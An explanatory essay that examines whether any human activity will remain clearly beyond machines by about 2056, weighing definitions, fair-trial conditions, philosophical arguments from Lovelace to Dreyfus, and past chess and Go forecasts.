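# Will Any Human Activity Still Be Clearly Beyond Machines in Thirty Years?

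## What the claim says and what would show it true or false

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people use their intelligence, such as playing chess or translating a letter. Researchers and critics have argued about the limits of these machines since the field began. One position is that at some point by about 2056, thirty years from 2026, no human activity will be clearly beyond machines. An activity is clearly beyond machines if they fail at it in fair trials, so that informed people agree they cannot do it. If informed people reasonably disagree about whether machines match humans at an activity, it is contested and does not count against the claim.

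The Rice University computer scientist Moshe Vardi made a similar but bolder forecast. He expected machines to be capable of almost any human job within thirty years, according to *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016), and spoke of them outperforming people at almost any task. Unlike Vardi's forecast, the claim allows no exceptions, but it also doesn't require machines to outperform people.

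Most of today's general-purpose AI is built on large language models, which are programs trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. With further training, the same program answers questions and writes software, and its makers can connect it to a web browser or, in some robots, to cameras and motors. Researchers compare such systems with one another and with people mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of doctoral-level science questions, specialists average about 70%, and leading models had reached 85 to 88% when *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) appeared. But answering science questions is a different activity from doing science, and benchmarks become less useful over time. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation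 RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years and that test questions leak into training data.

### The wording

Because the claim is worded "at some point", it is true if there is any date before about 2056 on which every activity is either contested or lost to machines. If that happens in 2050, the claim stays true even if people invent a sport in 2051 that no robot can play. The claim is false if at least one activity is clearly beyond machines on every date in the window, though it need not be the same activity throughout. Machines seldom lose an ability once somebody has built it, so in practice the question is whether any activity is still clearly beyond them at the end of the window.

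The claim that no human activity will still be clearly beyond machines in thirty years is false if even one still is, however well machines do on average. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored the OpenAI model GPT-5 on ten mental abilities worth ten points each. GPT-5 got 57 points out of 100, with full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. These 2025 scores are weak evidence about current models, but a zero like that would count against a claim about every activity, whatever the total score.

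The answer also depends partly on how finely we divide activities. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked AI researchers about 39 separate tasks, including folding laundry and wiring a house. We could group these under "housework" and "building", or divide them further and count rewiring a damp Victorian cellar as its own activity. Dividing activities more finely makes it more likely that at least one will remain beyond machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection to definitions based on outperforming humans: people can widen or narrow the set of tasks after the fact, and the party making the claim usually picks the set. A workable rule is to let the sceptic choose, before the trial, any activity that people already practise and recognise as a single activity.

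The word "clearly" moves the test from what machines can do to what informed people can agree about. People are more likely to disagree about whether a machine falls short when success is hard to measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) points out that people commonly expect creative work to be both novel and good, and that judgments of what is good are highly subjective. Poetry may therefore become contested well before plumbing does, partly for reasons that have little to do with how good the poems are. A single contrarian is not enough to make an activity contested; reasonable people have to disagree about what trials of it show.

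"About thirty years" is deliberately loose. An activity that machines mastered in 2058 would hardly count against the claim, but one that seemed beyond them until 2100 would.

### Some activities sorted

Machines have overtaken humans at chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) notes that the best computers are plainly better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, and that writing a program to beat him is no longer particularly hard.

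Whether AI has surpassed doctors at diagnosing difficult illnesses from written cases is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists this among the tasks on which AI has passed the human baseline, but the result comes from a vendor's own preprint, and the doctors in the comparison were generalists working without a search engine. These are fair objections, though it is also fair to say that the system did well.

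Housework as a whole, in an ordinary home, is still clearly beyond machines. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* puts household tasks for robots among those where people keep the advantage. For the claim to come true, machines must become at least as good at cleaning a stranger's kitchen as they already are at diagnosis, though not necessarily as good as they are at chess.

### Conditions of a fair trial

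To test the claim, we have to decide whether the machine must match the average person, an expert or the best human alive, because their abilities can differ widely.

 

A student who has just passed calculus is better at it than most adults but not better than professional mathematicians, so "human level" could mean almost anything in between. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the word "human" has no fixed reference point, since people differ so much in schooling, culture and access to tools. Researchers who need a number simply choose one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines "Expert" on its scale as at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Burnell and colleagues would instead sample adults with a secondary education and measure what share of them a system outperforms. They also consider requiring a system to equal the best person in the sample, but warn that the uncertainty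 around a maximum is hard to quantify.

The choice of which human to compare machines with can shift a verdict by many years. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an older review, traces programs for limit hold'em, a form of poker. Loki played better than the average human in 1997, but no program was unbeatable until Cepheus in 2015. That gap of 18 years is more than half the claim's window. In sorting photographs into categories, machines took about two years to go from average human accuracy to half the human error rate. The sensible comparison for this claim is with a competent practitioner. The average person cannot perform surgery, so beating the average person at it would show very little. Requiring a machine to beat the best human alive makes the claim much harder to satisfy, particularly in the arts, where a sceptic could insist on a writer as good as Tolstoy.

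The claim allows a different machine for each activity, so a chess program counts for chess even if it can do nothing else. This makes the claim easier to satisfy than any forecast about one all-round system, though perhaps less so than it seems, because versatility is something people do too. A farmhand may mend a pump, calm a horse, fill in a tax form and learn a new job, all in one day. If that counts as one activity, a collection of specialized machines won't match it unless something can choose among them and learn tasks that none of them can do.

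"Unaided" rules out human help during the work, which matters most in activities where people and machines now work together. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rated machines superhuman at still pictures but added that they required human input. If a person who writes the request, throws away nine pictures and keeps the tenth counts as part of the machine, then machines overtook people at pictures early; if not, the selecting still has to be automated. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools and giving the people in the comparison the same ones. There has to be a limit on the tools people can use, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, because people with unlimited technology could first build a superior machine and then use it to do the task, so that no machine could ever overtake them. It is reasonable to allow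 people the ordinary tools of the trade, but not AI that does the work.

One success is not enough either. A machine that cooks one good dinner in ten has not matched a cook. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. They also want test questions the system has not seen before and an independent party to check the results.

Finally, the claim is about what machines can do, not whether people use them. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, even if none would choose to. Without such a rule, an obscure craft could refute the claim only because nobody had tried to automate it. Adoption would be a much harder test. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to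 four decades after firms first adopted electricity. Even with a two-decade delay, machines would need the relevant abilities by about 2036 to have changed working life by 2056. Software can spread much faster than electric motors did, as Sarma and colleagues add, but hospitals and building sites may not adopt it that quickly.

### HLMI, full automation of labor and AGI

Forecasters rarely ask about the claim itself. They ask about neighbouring events, and the definitions decide how far the answers carry over.

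High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as Grace and colleagues define it, exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition excludes aspects of tasks in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, but the claim does not. The arrival of HLMI in 2045 would therefore make the claim true by then unless machines would still fail a fair trial at something the definition excludes. For example, informed people could still agree that a machine cannot do what a juror does.

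The converse does not hold, because an activity can be contested while people are still somewhat better at it. It can also be contested, or even lost, while people are cheaper. A robot that cooked as well as a restaurant chef at ten times the cost would take the chef off the list of hold-outs without meeting the standard for HLMI. A date for HLMI is therefore a late estimate of when no activity will be clearly beyond machines, leaving aside the jurors.

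Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. This definition also sets aside any advantage that comes from simply being human. Grace and colleagues reason that, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, HLMI would either imply FAOL or bring it close, but their respondents dated the two events decades apart. FAOL does not quite cover the claim, since people do many things outside any occupation.

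Definitions of HLMI vary. Sarma and colleagues use an older one by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Machines could meet this definition while some professions remained beyond them, so HLMI in this sense would not establish the claim.

The same problem affects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues define it as one with the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and deliberately leave out physical skills. A machine could meet either definition and still be unable to change a tyre. The claim also doesn't strictly imply AGI, because a separate machine could match people at each activity,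 though the difficulty about the versatile farmhand would still apply.

### The arithmetic of the last hold-out

Because the claim covers every activity, it can be doubtful even when each one looks nearly certain to stop being clearly beyond machines. Suppose 20 activities are in question, and each has a 95% chance of no longer being clearly beyond machines by 2056. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that this happens for all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 such activities, it is about 0.6%. For the chance across all 20 to be 95%, each activity would need a chance of about 99.7%.

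Now suppose all 20 have the same outcome because one obstacle accounts for them all. Then the chance for the set is 95%. The forecast for each activity is the same in both cases, and only the link between the activities differs.

Reality probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody builds a machine general enough to do all 20 activities, and that otherwise machines have a 90% chance of mastering each one, independently of the rest. Each activity then has a 95% chance of being mastered, and the chance that all 20 are is about 56%. If the general machine instead has a 90% chance, and each activity has a 50% chance without it, the chance for each activity is still 95%, but the chance for all 20 rises to 90%. So even if two people agree about every activity, the one who expects progress to come from general systems can consistently give the claim high odds,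 while the one who expects each activity to need separate work should not.

However closely the activities are linked, the chance that all of them become contested can't exceed the chance for the hardest one. If some craft has only a 30% chance of becoming contested by 2056, the claim has at most a 30% chance of being true. Grace and colleagues came close to this reasoning when they asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, and to estimate when that would happen, before asking about all occupations together.

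## Arguments that some activities must stay beyond machines

A proof that one activity must always stay beyond machines would show that the claim is false, however fast machines improve. Philosophers, mathematicians and a brain surgeon have offered arguments of this kind, the oldest about a century before the first electronic computers. Only some of these arguments are about what machines can do. The rest are about what machines can feel or understand, which the claim doesn't cover because it is only about how machines perform in fair trials.

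### Originality

In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), the mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to do. Later critics used the remark to argue that any activity that calls for originality is beyond machines, because a machine does only what people have told it to do, and whatever it produces therefore originated with people.

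Lovelace was less dismissive than this suggests. In another note she supposed that the engine might compose elaborate music of any length if someone could express the relations between notes in terms of its operations. She evidently thought that a machine could produce new music without originating it. On that view, originality is about who deserves the credit, which a panel of listeners could not settle. In 1887 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a complaint that a trial could settle, writing that a reasoning machine has no initiative and "cannot find its own problems". The 2026 article *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* quotes his remark beside Lovelace's.

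Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950). The paper also introduced his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of instructions at once. He didn't expect this to persuade critics, who could attribute the surprise to a creative act of his own. His better answer was that machines could learn. He proposed programming something like a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and teaching it, partly with rewards and punishments. He predicted that the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine.

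This is roughly what happened with AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the master Lee Sedol in 2016. *Are people smarter than machines?* (Maguire, Moser and Maguire, 2020) notes that its makers worked about a mile from Lovelace's London house. The programmers had ordered AlphaGo to learn, but none of them could have hoped to beat Lee, so they could not have ordered its moves.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) restates the argument to account for machines that learn. A learning system improves at an objective that people set, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code. The great changes of framework in science were not improvements on any such objective, and Klainerman asks what the loss function (the error score that training reduces) would have been for discovering calculus or evolution. These systems also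 learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that led to them. He concludes that AI's recent results, though impressive, do not show that it can invent new concepts and theories.

He illustrates the difference with the equation of the fifth degree. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots will solve it. Évariste Galois then explained why, using the symmetries among the solutions. His theory transformed algebra, while mathematicians nearly forgot Abel's proof. On this view, machines might produce any number of proofs like Abel's without producing a theory like Galois's.

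The question about loss functions could also be asked of evolution, which had none for calculus. Natural selection favoured animals that left descendants, and one by-product was a brain that could invent calculus. So a process with a narrow objective can produce a very general ability, though this one took hundreds of millions of years and nobody knows how much computation engineers would need to do the same. Klainerman makes a stronger point when he asks people who predict such an ability to explain how it would come about, but the lack of an explanation doesn't make it impossible. He forecasts, but does not prove, that major new ideas for AI will remain the work of humans "for the foreseeable future". He also reports the opposite forecast from Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and expects machines to be superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at coming up with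 insightful definitions.

### Feeling and understanding

The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson gave the best-known argument from feeling in a 1949 lecture, which Turing quotes. Jefferson would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of its own thoughts and feelings, not by "the chance fall of symbols", and knew that it had written it. His premises are that a real sonnet comes from feeling and that no mechanism feels. It follows that no mechanism can write a real sonnet, however good the poem is.

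Turing answered that if we can know that a machine thinks only by being that machine, the same is true of another person, yet in practice we go by what people say. He imagined an examiner asking a machine that had written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing thought that if a machine could keep up answers like these, Jefferson would no longer dismiss it as an easy contrivance.

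*Can Machines Think?*, an early article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that "I feel toothache" would not have the same significance for us if it came from a machine, and that we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. That may well be right, but the quality of a machine's sonnet doesn't depend on whether the machine feels toothache.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made a related argument about understanding, using a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which symbols to copy out and pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, and a computer running a program does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.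 Many philosophers reply that the man and the rule book together understand Chinese even if the man alone does not.

Searle assumes from the start that the room answers perfectly, so a machine that worked in the same way would pass every fair test of answering questions in Chinese. Even if he is right, his argument would count against the claim only for activities that consist partly in understanding or feeling something, as friendship may.

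Turing also listed things that people said a machine would never do, including being kind, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing something really new. People usually gave no reasons, and he suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and good for one narrow purpose. He blamed many of those machines' limitations on how little they could store.

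Turing thought some of the objections were confused. An abstract machine never malfunctions, so in one sense machines cannot make mistakes, but a machine that generalises from past cases will sometimes reach a false conclusion, just as a person does. He accepted that somebody might make a machine that enjoyed strawberries, but thought the attempt would be idiotic. Since 1950, learning from experience has plainly come off the list of things machines supposedly cannot do. Enjoying strawberries is still on it, though it is hard to say how anyone would test for that.

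Turing's replies to the claim that some activities must stay beyond machines apply to typed conversation but not to physical work such as plumbing. He designed the imitation game to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones, and he didn't want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in beauty competitions.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought that mathematical logic had settled the question. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, started from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. In plain terms the argument runs as follows:

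1. A formal system is a list of starting assumptions together with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. Take one that is strong enough for simple arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial.
2. Gödel showed how to write a sentence in the language of that system which amounts to "the system does not prove this sentence".
3. If the system did prove the sentence, it would contradict itself.
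4. A consistent system therefore does not prove the sentence. Since this is exactly what the sentence states, the sentence is true.
5. A machine is a formal system in physical form. If it is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a true sentence that it can never produce as true.
6. We can see that the sentence is true. We can therefore do something that this machine cannot, and the same goes for any other machine.

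Lucas concluded that minds are essentially different from machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and proposed, as a physical explanation, that the brain uses some undiscovered physics that no computer program can reproduce. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that if Lucas is right, nobody could build a machine with the same mental abilities as people, even in principle. It adds that critics have raised numerous objections.

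The most important objection is that we can't simply see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that the sentence is true *if* the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too. To assert the sentence outright, a person has to know that the system is consistent, and nobody would know this about a program complicated enough to match a human mathematician.

We also don't know that people reason consistently. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms he thought were sound, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction. If human reasoning is inconsistent, Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it and gives us no reason to think it isn't mechanical. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are slips, which we correct when we notice them, but engineers could build a machine that corrects its slips too.

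Turing had answered a similar argument eleven years earlier, one based on his own theorem about computers. He wrote that people give too many wrong answers themselves to be very pleased when a machine gives one. He added that a person who finds a question that one machine gets wrong has not outdone every machine, since another may be able to answer it. He didn't think the matter trivial, though. Maguire and colleagues quote a 1948 report in which he allowed that human intelligence seems able to find ever more powerful methods, "transcending" those of machines that must never give a wrong answer.

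A reply to Lucas the following year, also titled *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), compared his argument to a "logical conjuring-trick". The trick also works on people. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", although everyone else can see that it is true. Few of us would conclude from this that Lucas lacked a mental power the rest of us have.

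Even if the argument were sound, it would not weaken the claim much. The activity beyond machines would be recognising that a sentence tailored to each machine is true. That sentence has to contain a description of the machine, so for a large language model it would run to billions of symbols, too many for any person to read. The claim also allows a different machine for each activity, so it is enough if some other machine can recognise that the sentence is true.

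Maguire and colleagues derive a different limit from the theory of computation. They prove that however many questions an examiner asks, there could be a machine that answers all of them correctly but gets wrong one that the examiner didn't ask. No finite test can therefore establish that a machine fully equals human ability. But the same is true of people, and we let surgeons operate even though their records don't prove that their next operation will succeed.

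### Skill, taste and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that skill does not consist in following rules. He and his brother Stuart later used driving as an example. A learner changes gear at a speed the instructor gave, while an experienced driver does it by feel and may be unable to state any rule. Dreyfus also held that we notice what matters in a situation because we have bodies with needs and have grown up among other people. He concluded that everyday human skill is beyond a computer program, which is a set of explicit rules for handling symbols and has no body or upbringing.

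Turing had anticipated part of this. He agreed that nobody could write down rules of conduct for every eventuality, such as a traffic light that shows red and green together. But people's behaviour may still obey laws of nature, whether or not they are following rules they could state, and so may a machine's. Engineers now train a neural network to recognise faces by adjusting millions of numerical settings until its answers improve, rather than trying to write down how to do it. Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but most AI researchers have since stopped relying on them.

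Taste is a good test of whether machines can pick up what people can't put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including book deals, acceptances of scientific papers and votes on jokes. They tried to predict which texts people preferred using programs that checked definite features, a language model that applied written criteria, and another model trained directly on the texts and judgments. They estimate that people could articulate at least 85% of the preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61 to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. The unstated part tended to be larger where more people took part in the judgment. The researchers suggest that AI may never surpass humans in fields such as creative writing, where taste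 is widely shared but hard to state.

Spangher and colleagues define the part of people's taste that the written criteria missed as the part that their trained model could still predict, so a machine did learn it from examples. The sociologist Harry Collins and others call such unstated know-how tacit knowledge, and Spangher and colleagues do not claim that their model captures all of it. Recognising a good story is also easier than writing one. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a machine can't learn a skill merely because nobody can put it into words.

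Dreyfus's point about the body has held up better. When neural networks became popular, he argued that they would generalise as we do only if they shared our needs and had bodies like ours. Klainerman similarly argues that cameras and mechanical limbs do not give a machine hunger, pain or fear, all of which shape how people think. But to establish that an activity is beyond machines, the argument must also show that a machine without these experiences could never do that activity as well as someone who has them. This is false for chess, where programs beat human players without having any of these experiences.

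### Learning human behaviour from data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues argue mathematically against the main method of present-day AI, learning from data. They imagine an engineer who can draw error-free examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method. She must find a program of limited length that responds as a person might, at least somewhat more often than chance would. They prove that no method is guaranteed to do this in a feasible time, unless a widely held conjecture about hard computational problems is false. A feasible time here is one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the situations. They conclude that learning from data will not produce human-like AI in practice, though they don't deny that a computer could in principle think as people do.

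The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in the same year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the examples. The proof covers every pattern of behaviour that the examples could follow, including the hardest possible ones to learn, but human behaviour is one particular pattern with a great deal of regularity. Guerzhoy argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and taking account of the kinds of pattern that a particular learning system learns easily.

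Language models already continue human writing far better than chance. This suggests that human behaviour is not among the cases that are too hard to learn, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes how the difficulty grows as situations get larger. Even a repaired proof would cover only imitation, which the claim does not require. A machine can match people at chess without playing as they do. Engineers can also build knowledge into a machine or let it practise against itself, instead of training it on examples of what people do.

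### The brain as a physical system

The main argument on the other side is that the brain is a machine, and that in time we will be able to emulate it by reproducing what its parts do in enough detail to get the same behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers set out this argument in a 2010 paper, *The Singularity*. An emulation would have human-level intelligence, so he concludes that there will be human-level AI unless something prevents us from building it. For physical work the argument also needs an equally capable body, but bodies are physical systems too.

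Turing supplied some of the support for the view that some activities must stay beyond machines. A digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that moves between separate, definite states, but the nervous system is not such a machine, because a small difference in one nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. Turing replied that the mimicry doesn't have to be exact. Suppose an interrogator is trying to tell a digital computer from an analogue calculating machine whose answers are slightly off, and asks for the value of pi. The digital computer could not predict exactly which answer the analogue machine would give, but it could choose among values from 3.12 to 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the interrogator would find it very hard to distinguish the two.

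Klainerman rejects the first premise. He holds that reality extends beyond the physical world and that the mind explores this larger reality when it does mathematics. Penrose's undiscovered physics would be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the claim covers machines of any kind, not only programs. If brains can exploit this physics, engineers could in principle build a device that does too.

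The argument from the brain gives good reason to doubt that any ability is permanently beyond machines, but even if all its premises are true, it doesn't show whether machines will have every ability by 2056 or only by 2500. Chalmers argued that human-level AI would come "before long", by which he meant within centuries. Something can be physically possible and still take a long time to build. Living cells are physical systems that copy themselves all over the planet, yet biologists and chemists have been trying for about seventy years to make one from ordinary chemicals, as Klainerman recalls. In 2017 John Sutherland, a leading researcher on the origin of life, wrote that they were "not yet close".

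### Aims that change along the way

Some people expect humans to remain involved in certain kinds of work however capable machines become. Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) give several reasons in *The Boundaries of Automation*. A machine that designs food may benefit from human senses such as taste and smell, though the paper's argument doesn't depend on this, because later machines might reproduce the benefit. Human participation can also be worthwhile in itself, as when a student works through a proof to learn, or necessary for accountability, as when a physician has to authorise a treatment.

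Their main argument concerns tasks whose aim is not settled at the start. For example, someone might ask an AI system for a picture of a modern coffee shop and realise, after seeing a few versions, that she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café. The pictures changed what counts as success only because she looked at them and responded. On this view, if a task's aim forms through a person's participation, no machine can complete the task without that person.

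A very capable machine might predict where she would end up and draw the café straight away. Fourati and colleagues answer that she might reject it, because she would not have made the comparisons that would have led her to want it. They add that some explorations never settle on a final aim, so the machine would have nothing to predict.

This is a persuasive account of how people come to want things, but it doesn't identify an activity that is beyond machines. Clients change their minds with human illustrators too, and that doesn't show that illustrators can't draw. A fair test would give the illustrator and the machine the same client. The only thing the machine could not do is decide for the client what she wants.

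### Activities in which being human is part of the task

Other activities besides making up one's own mind also seem closed to machines almost by definition. Courts choose jurors from among citizens, so a machine can't serve however well it weighs the evidence. Olympic events are for human athletes, so a robot that ran 100 metres in eight seconds would not be the champion. Testifying seems closed to machines because a witness must answer under oath for what she says she saw. Friends care about each other, and perhaps a machine can't care about anyone.

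In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished two kinds of action. People are content to carry out some actions, such as dialling a telephone number, with much the same movements every time, and a machine can copy those. Other actions take different forms in different circumstances, and only someone who understands the society in which they take place can perform them properly. Writing a genuine love letter is an action of the second kind, because a standard text sent to every recipient would not be one. Language models have made this less convincing as a point about wording, because they can vary a letter endlessly to suit its reader. It remains doubtful whether a machine's letter could be genuine, because a love letter is supposed to come from someone who is in love.

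On one view, activities that require a human refute the claim that no human activity will still be clearly beyond machines in thirty years. The claim covers every human activity, including familiar ones such as serving on a jury or running in the Olympics, which no machine can do. This view follows the claim's wording, but it makes evidence about machines irrelevant, because the claim would have been false before anyone built a computer and would stay false whatever machines learned to do.

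The other answer is that these activities fall outside the claim, because a machine barred from an activity has not been fairly tested at it. A man of forty can't win a chess tournament for children under twelve, but nobody concludes that he plays worse than they do. Likewise, no computer can become world chess champion under the present rules, yet people still agree that computers have overtaken us at chess. Turing made the same point about humans when he declined to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

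The second answer makes for a better question, but it can be abused. Someone defending the claim could exclude any activity still beyond machines by calling it essentially human. To prevent this, we can imagine a machine that performs as well as a competent person in every respect an observer could check. If people would still refuse to count it as doing the activity, the machine lacks a status rather than an ability, and the claim covers only abilities. Jury service involves both. Eligibility is a legal status, which a legislature could change. Following weeks of evidence, judging whether a nervous witness is lying and debating the case with eleven other people are abilities, and if machines are clearly worse at them in 2056, the claim is false.

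Testimony is a harder case. A machine with a camera can report what it recorded, and whether it may take an oath is again a legal question. But a court or a historian may want to hear from someone who lived through a famine. A machine could write an account that no reader could tell from a survivor's, but it would be a forgery. Better writing would not change that, because the court or historian wants to hear from a person who lived through it.

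Whether a machine could write a genuine love letter or be a genuine friend depends on whether it can feel anything, so Jefferson's and Searle's arguments do matter here. A machine that felt nothing could still write love letters for a tongue-tied suitor to sign, as Cyrano does for another man in Edmond Rostand's play, but it could not write a genuine one on its own behalf. If informed people agree in 2056 that machines feel nothing, genuine love letters and friendship will count against the claim on the first answer, while on the second only what machines can be observed to do will matter. If informed people reasonably disagree about machine feeling, these activities are contested and do not count against the claim on either answer. In any case, ordinary trials can test much of what friends do, such as remembering what you were worried about last spring, noticing when you have stopped eating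 and coming round to help carry the sofa downstairs.

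## Past predictions of limits and breakthroughs, checked against events

Even if no ability is permanently beyond machines, the question covers only the next thirty years, so it matters how long each ability takes to build. People have been forecasting this since the 1950s, and we can now check many of their forecasts. Some named activities that machines would not master but later did, while others expected machines to do nearly everything by dates that have since passed.

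### Chess

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Simon had delivered the paper as a banquet speech in November 1957, so the deadline was 1967.

Simon and Newell's evidence was a handful of programs, which Simon described in passages that Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. One program had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O, another found proofs in logic, and several could play basic chess. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few". But he and Newell believed these programs worked as people do, by using heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out a few promising options instead of examining them all. If they were right,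 developing the same methods further would be enough to reach champion-level chess.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) checked the forecast two years before its deadline. He found that the chess program Newell and Simon had built with a colleague had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice. He also argued that little improvement was likely. A good player notices something, such as an undefended rook, before working out any moves, and Dreyfus thought this came from a vague awareness of the whole board. A program has to list possible moves, which soon become too numerous to handle, or follow rules about which pieces are in danger. But whether one piece is in danger depends on the rest of the position, including the danger to other pieces, so an exact definition would be circular. He concluded that significant progress in chess would have to wait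 for "computers of an entirely different sort".

The MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, an essay now on the website The Daily Papert. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine a working method as evidence that no method could work. In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT that was still far from being able to beat a champion.

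By 1979 many people accepted that computers could play decent chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter thought that a program that could beat anyone would have to be generally intelligent, and might reply to an invitation to play, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry" (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). The world champion Garry Kasparov took a similar view in 1989, after beating a forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue. He reasoned that a computer able to beat the champion could also write the best plays, which he considered impossible (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*).

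Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. It used 480 custom chess chips to examine about 200 million moves a second. Hoekenga recounts that the engineer Claude Shannon described this approach, known as brute force, in 1950 and rejected it as slow and impractical. Deep Blue was nothing like the program Hofstadter imagined. Davis, writing after Kasparov won an earlier match in 1996, pointed out that Deep Blue couldn't say whether a bishop on a black square would ever reach a white one.

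Simon and Dreyfus made the same mistake about chess. Both assumed that a champion program would have to pick out promising moves roughly as people do, and disagreed only about whether programmers could soon write one that did. They were right about how people play. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked players to think aloud, and found that the strongest considered better moves than those just below them, but not more moves. But a machine could win without this skill by examining millions of moves every second, including the bad ones.

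### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, sceptics turned to Go, which is played with black and white stones on a board of 361 points. After one move each, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. It's also hard to tell who is winning in Go. In chess, losing a queen for nothing is plainly bad, but the value of a Go stone may become clear only many moves later. Programs therefore played Go very badly, and in 1998 strong amateurs could beat them after giving them a head start of 25 stones or more.

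The astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go. He added that a reasonably intelligent beginner could learn to beat every existing program within a few months, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Jonathan Schaeffer, who built the champion checkers program Chinook, expected in 2001 that Go programs of world-championship quality would take "many decades", according to TechCentral. He was wrong, even though he had more experience of beating human champions with machines than almost anyone.

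DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, 19 years after Hut's remark. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that specialists had still thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. Lee had seen AlphaGo's games from the previous October and predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

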